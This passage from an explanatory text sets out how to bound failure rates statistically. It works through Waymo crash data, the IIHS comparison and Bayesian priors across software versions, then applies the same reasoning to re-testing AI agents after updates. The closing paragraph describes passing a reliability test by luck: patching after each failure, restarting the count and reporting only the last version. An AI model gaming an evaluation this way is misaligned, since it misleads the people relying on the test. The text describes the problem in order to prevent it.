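Some outcomes are still too rare to support a conclusion. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance. In Atlanta they had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which the company's chart shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over the same distance, so cars no safer than the average human driver would still have a 15% chance of having none.

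A claim about deaths is harder still to support. Waymo's total must have passed 275 million miles in July, but that threshold applies only if nobody died, and the company doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It says it hasn't driven far enough to test whether its fatal crash rate differs from that of human drivers. Data from the independent study described below show that human drivers on similar roads are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so about six would be expected in 271 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant if none of Waymo's three most serious crashes was fatal, but not if all three were.

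### Which human drivers, and which crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. It reported 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%).

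That result depends on what counts as a crash. During those years, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 372 reports about driverless Waymo cars, they marked 25 as "yes" and 39 as "maybe", and counted both. Counting only the 25 would raise the reduction to 88%, while counting all 372 would give Waymo a crash rate almost twice the human one. As with the AI judges of agent runs, the scorer's definition of a failure can affect the result more than the number of runs does.

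The choice of area also affects the comparison, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The same adjustment brings the IIHS figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles to within about 2% of Waymo's, but raises the San Francisco figure only to 1.87. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than its own benchmark, but would be about 64% lower than the adjusted IIHS figure.

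Waymo's choice is reasonable, since its cars should be compared with people driving on the same streets. But the gap shows how much an impressive percentage can depend on its denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crashes per mile can be fairly compared only when the locations and driving conditions also match.

Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than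 those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. There is no comparable benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Waymo's cars also drive empty part of the time, so there are fewer people in them to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. The company replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

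The precision of the comparison depends almost entirely on the smaller sample, which is Waymo's. Once the human benchmark covers a few hundred million miles, adding trillions more barely changes the confidence interval. The objection that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year is therefore a weaker one.

Infobae also quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who warns that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A reliability claim has the same limitation because it covers only the types of failure it specifies. For example, the table above has no row for a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching it.

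### Combining earlier evidence with clean miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) included that knowledge by using conservative Bayesian inference, the method introduced earlier that assumes the least favourable prior.

In their example, engineers aim for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, with a death rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Simulations and checks of the backup systems make them 90% confident that they have succeeded, and they claim nothing about the other 10%. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of its weight exactly at ε and 10% just above the human rate, p. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is at least

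0.9·e^(−εn) / [0.9·e^(−εn) + 0.1·e^(−pn)].

This reaches 95% at 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on the engineers' initial confidence. The 10% and 90% rows come from Zhao and colleagues, and the others use the same formula.

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
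| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The result in the last row depends entirely on the prior, which is the initial confidence that the system is free of dangerous faults. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to have no such faults. That record exists for simple backup systems that bring a car to a stop, but it is much more limited for the neural networks that do most of the driving.

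A single death raises the requirement in the 90% case from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion by their formula, while the ordinary exact bound would require 435 million. The least favourable prior now assumes that a good car has a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the lowest they consider possible. A death would be extremely unlikely with such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car is unsafe. If the lowest possible rate were 10⁻¹² instead, the requirement would be about 920 million miles. Few engineers could justify choosing one of these minimum rates over the other, so the method is much more useful before any deaths have occurred.

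### When the car changes

All of these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the Bayesian work, points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's cars and their surroundings change, and its 271 million miles combine many software and hardware releases because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each release.

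The combined figure measures how the service has performed so far, but it can hide a recent decline. If the injury-crash rate had been steady at 0.67 per million miles and then doubled for the latest 50 million miles, roughly three months of driving, the published reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%.

Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, a new release could accumulate 14.3 million miles in under four weeks. If it had no serious-injury crashes in that time, the 95% upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be just below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. The same test for deaths takes 275 million miles, or about 69 weeks, and the software will probably have changed again by then. Both tests also expose the public to the risk while the evidence is being collected.

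*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers are confident to some degree, φ, that version B is no more dangerous. The number of clean miles that B then needs depends on φ:

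- If φ is 100%, B needs no miles of its own, and all of A's count.
- If φ is 99%, B needs about 19 million.
- If φ is 80%, B needs about 170 million, more than A did.

The last figure arises because A started with 90% confidence that it had met the safety goal, and only part of that confidence carries over to B. If the engineers have separate evidence that B meets the goal, they can use it and may need far fewer miles.

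Another approach is to extrapolate from a trend. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted models to the rate at which human drivers took over from the software during 51 months of Waymo's tests, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. A release can still be bad after a long trend of improvement, and their later paper recommends such forecasts for planning but not for safety decisions.

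The same calculation with φ applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. Early results from a new city are weak evidence by themselves. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that rate was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. After 21 million miles, Waymo's own comparison showed 84% fewer injury crashes there. That success makes a similar result in the next city more plausible, but Waymo chose the five cities itself, so they are not a random sample.

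The record contains almost no miles in snow or on freeways. None of the five cities gets much snow, so reweighting past miles cannot show how the cars handle it. Waymo has driven little on freeways, and its comparison leaves them out. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, usually at speeds that give a car less time to react.

Waymo addresses this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a given release is safe enough to deploy. The company tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria before it carries passengers, then uses road data to check whether that process works. In one simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the process has repeatedly approved safe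 releases, that is some evidence that the next one will be safe. But this evidence is about the process, and each release counts as roughly one trial of it.

US regulators rely mainly on reports after the fact. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but they don't have to report how far their cars have driven. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation. If companies also reported mileage by software release, outsiders could see whether an update had made the cars worse.

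### Which of an agent's earlier runs still count

Language-model agents can change more abruptly than cars. A provider may replace the model overnight, and even a new temperature setting can substantially change the failure rate, as it did in the repeated coding tests.

Earlier runs can count towards a new claim only if there is a reason to think that the change didn't affect them. For the refund agent, the reasons might look like this:

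| Change | Earlier runs that count | Argument needed |
|---|---|---|
| New staff dashboard | All | The agent receives the same text, and its actions have the same effects |
| Stricter scoring rule, same agent | All, after rescoring | The logs contain everything the new rule needs |
| New tool for business customers | Runs for other customers | The harness hides the tool from the model in those runs |
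| Different mix of customers | All, after reweighting | The agent is the same, and the test included every kind of customer |
| New prompt, harness or model | None directly | Old runs can only serve as prior evidence |

The third row is easy to get wrong. Most harnesses list every available tool in the model's instructions, so a new tool changes the model's input even on tasks that don't need it. If the harness doesn't hide the tool, this case belongs in the last row.

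That row doesn't apply to a rule enforced by code, such as the refund limit. The guarantee holds after a change of model, as long as every payment still passes through the software.

For everything else in the last row, the method for new car versions shows how much prior evidence could help. Suppose that, before testing, the shop was 90% confident that version 3 fails in at most 0.1% of runs, and that version 3 then completed 299 runs without a failure. The table gives the number of failure-free runs version 4 needs before the shop can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of runs.

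| Confidence that version 4 is no worse | New clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 95% | 56 |
| 90% | 134 |
| 80% | 223 |

Confidence of 99% might be reasonable after a corrected typo in the prompt, but it would be hard to justify for a new model. At 80% confidence, the old record removes the need for only 76 of the 299 runs that the zero-failure rule would require without prior evidence.

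Testing again is usually the better choice, because an agent's runs are much cheaper than a car's miles. At GPT-6 Astra's cost on ShellBench, 299 runs would come to about $330. Reviewers would need another 25 hours to read the conversations, still far less than the 69 weeks a robotaxi fleet needs. The shop can reuse its written requirements and scoring instructions, and it can run both versions on the old tasks to look for new faults. If developers have used the old tasks to improve the agent, the shop needs fresh ones for the bound, since version 4 may have learned to handle the old tasks in particular.

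Frequent updates also let an agent pass by luck. Suppose developers patch the agent after every failure, call the result a new version and restart the count from zero. If the patches don't help and the agent still fails in 1% of runs, it will eventually complete 299 clean runs in a row, after about 1,900 runs on average. If only the last version is reported, its record will look perfect. To prevent this, the shop has to report the failed versions too, and limit in advance how many versions may take the test. If ten are allowed, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 299 clean runs to 528.
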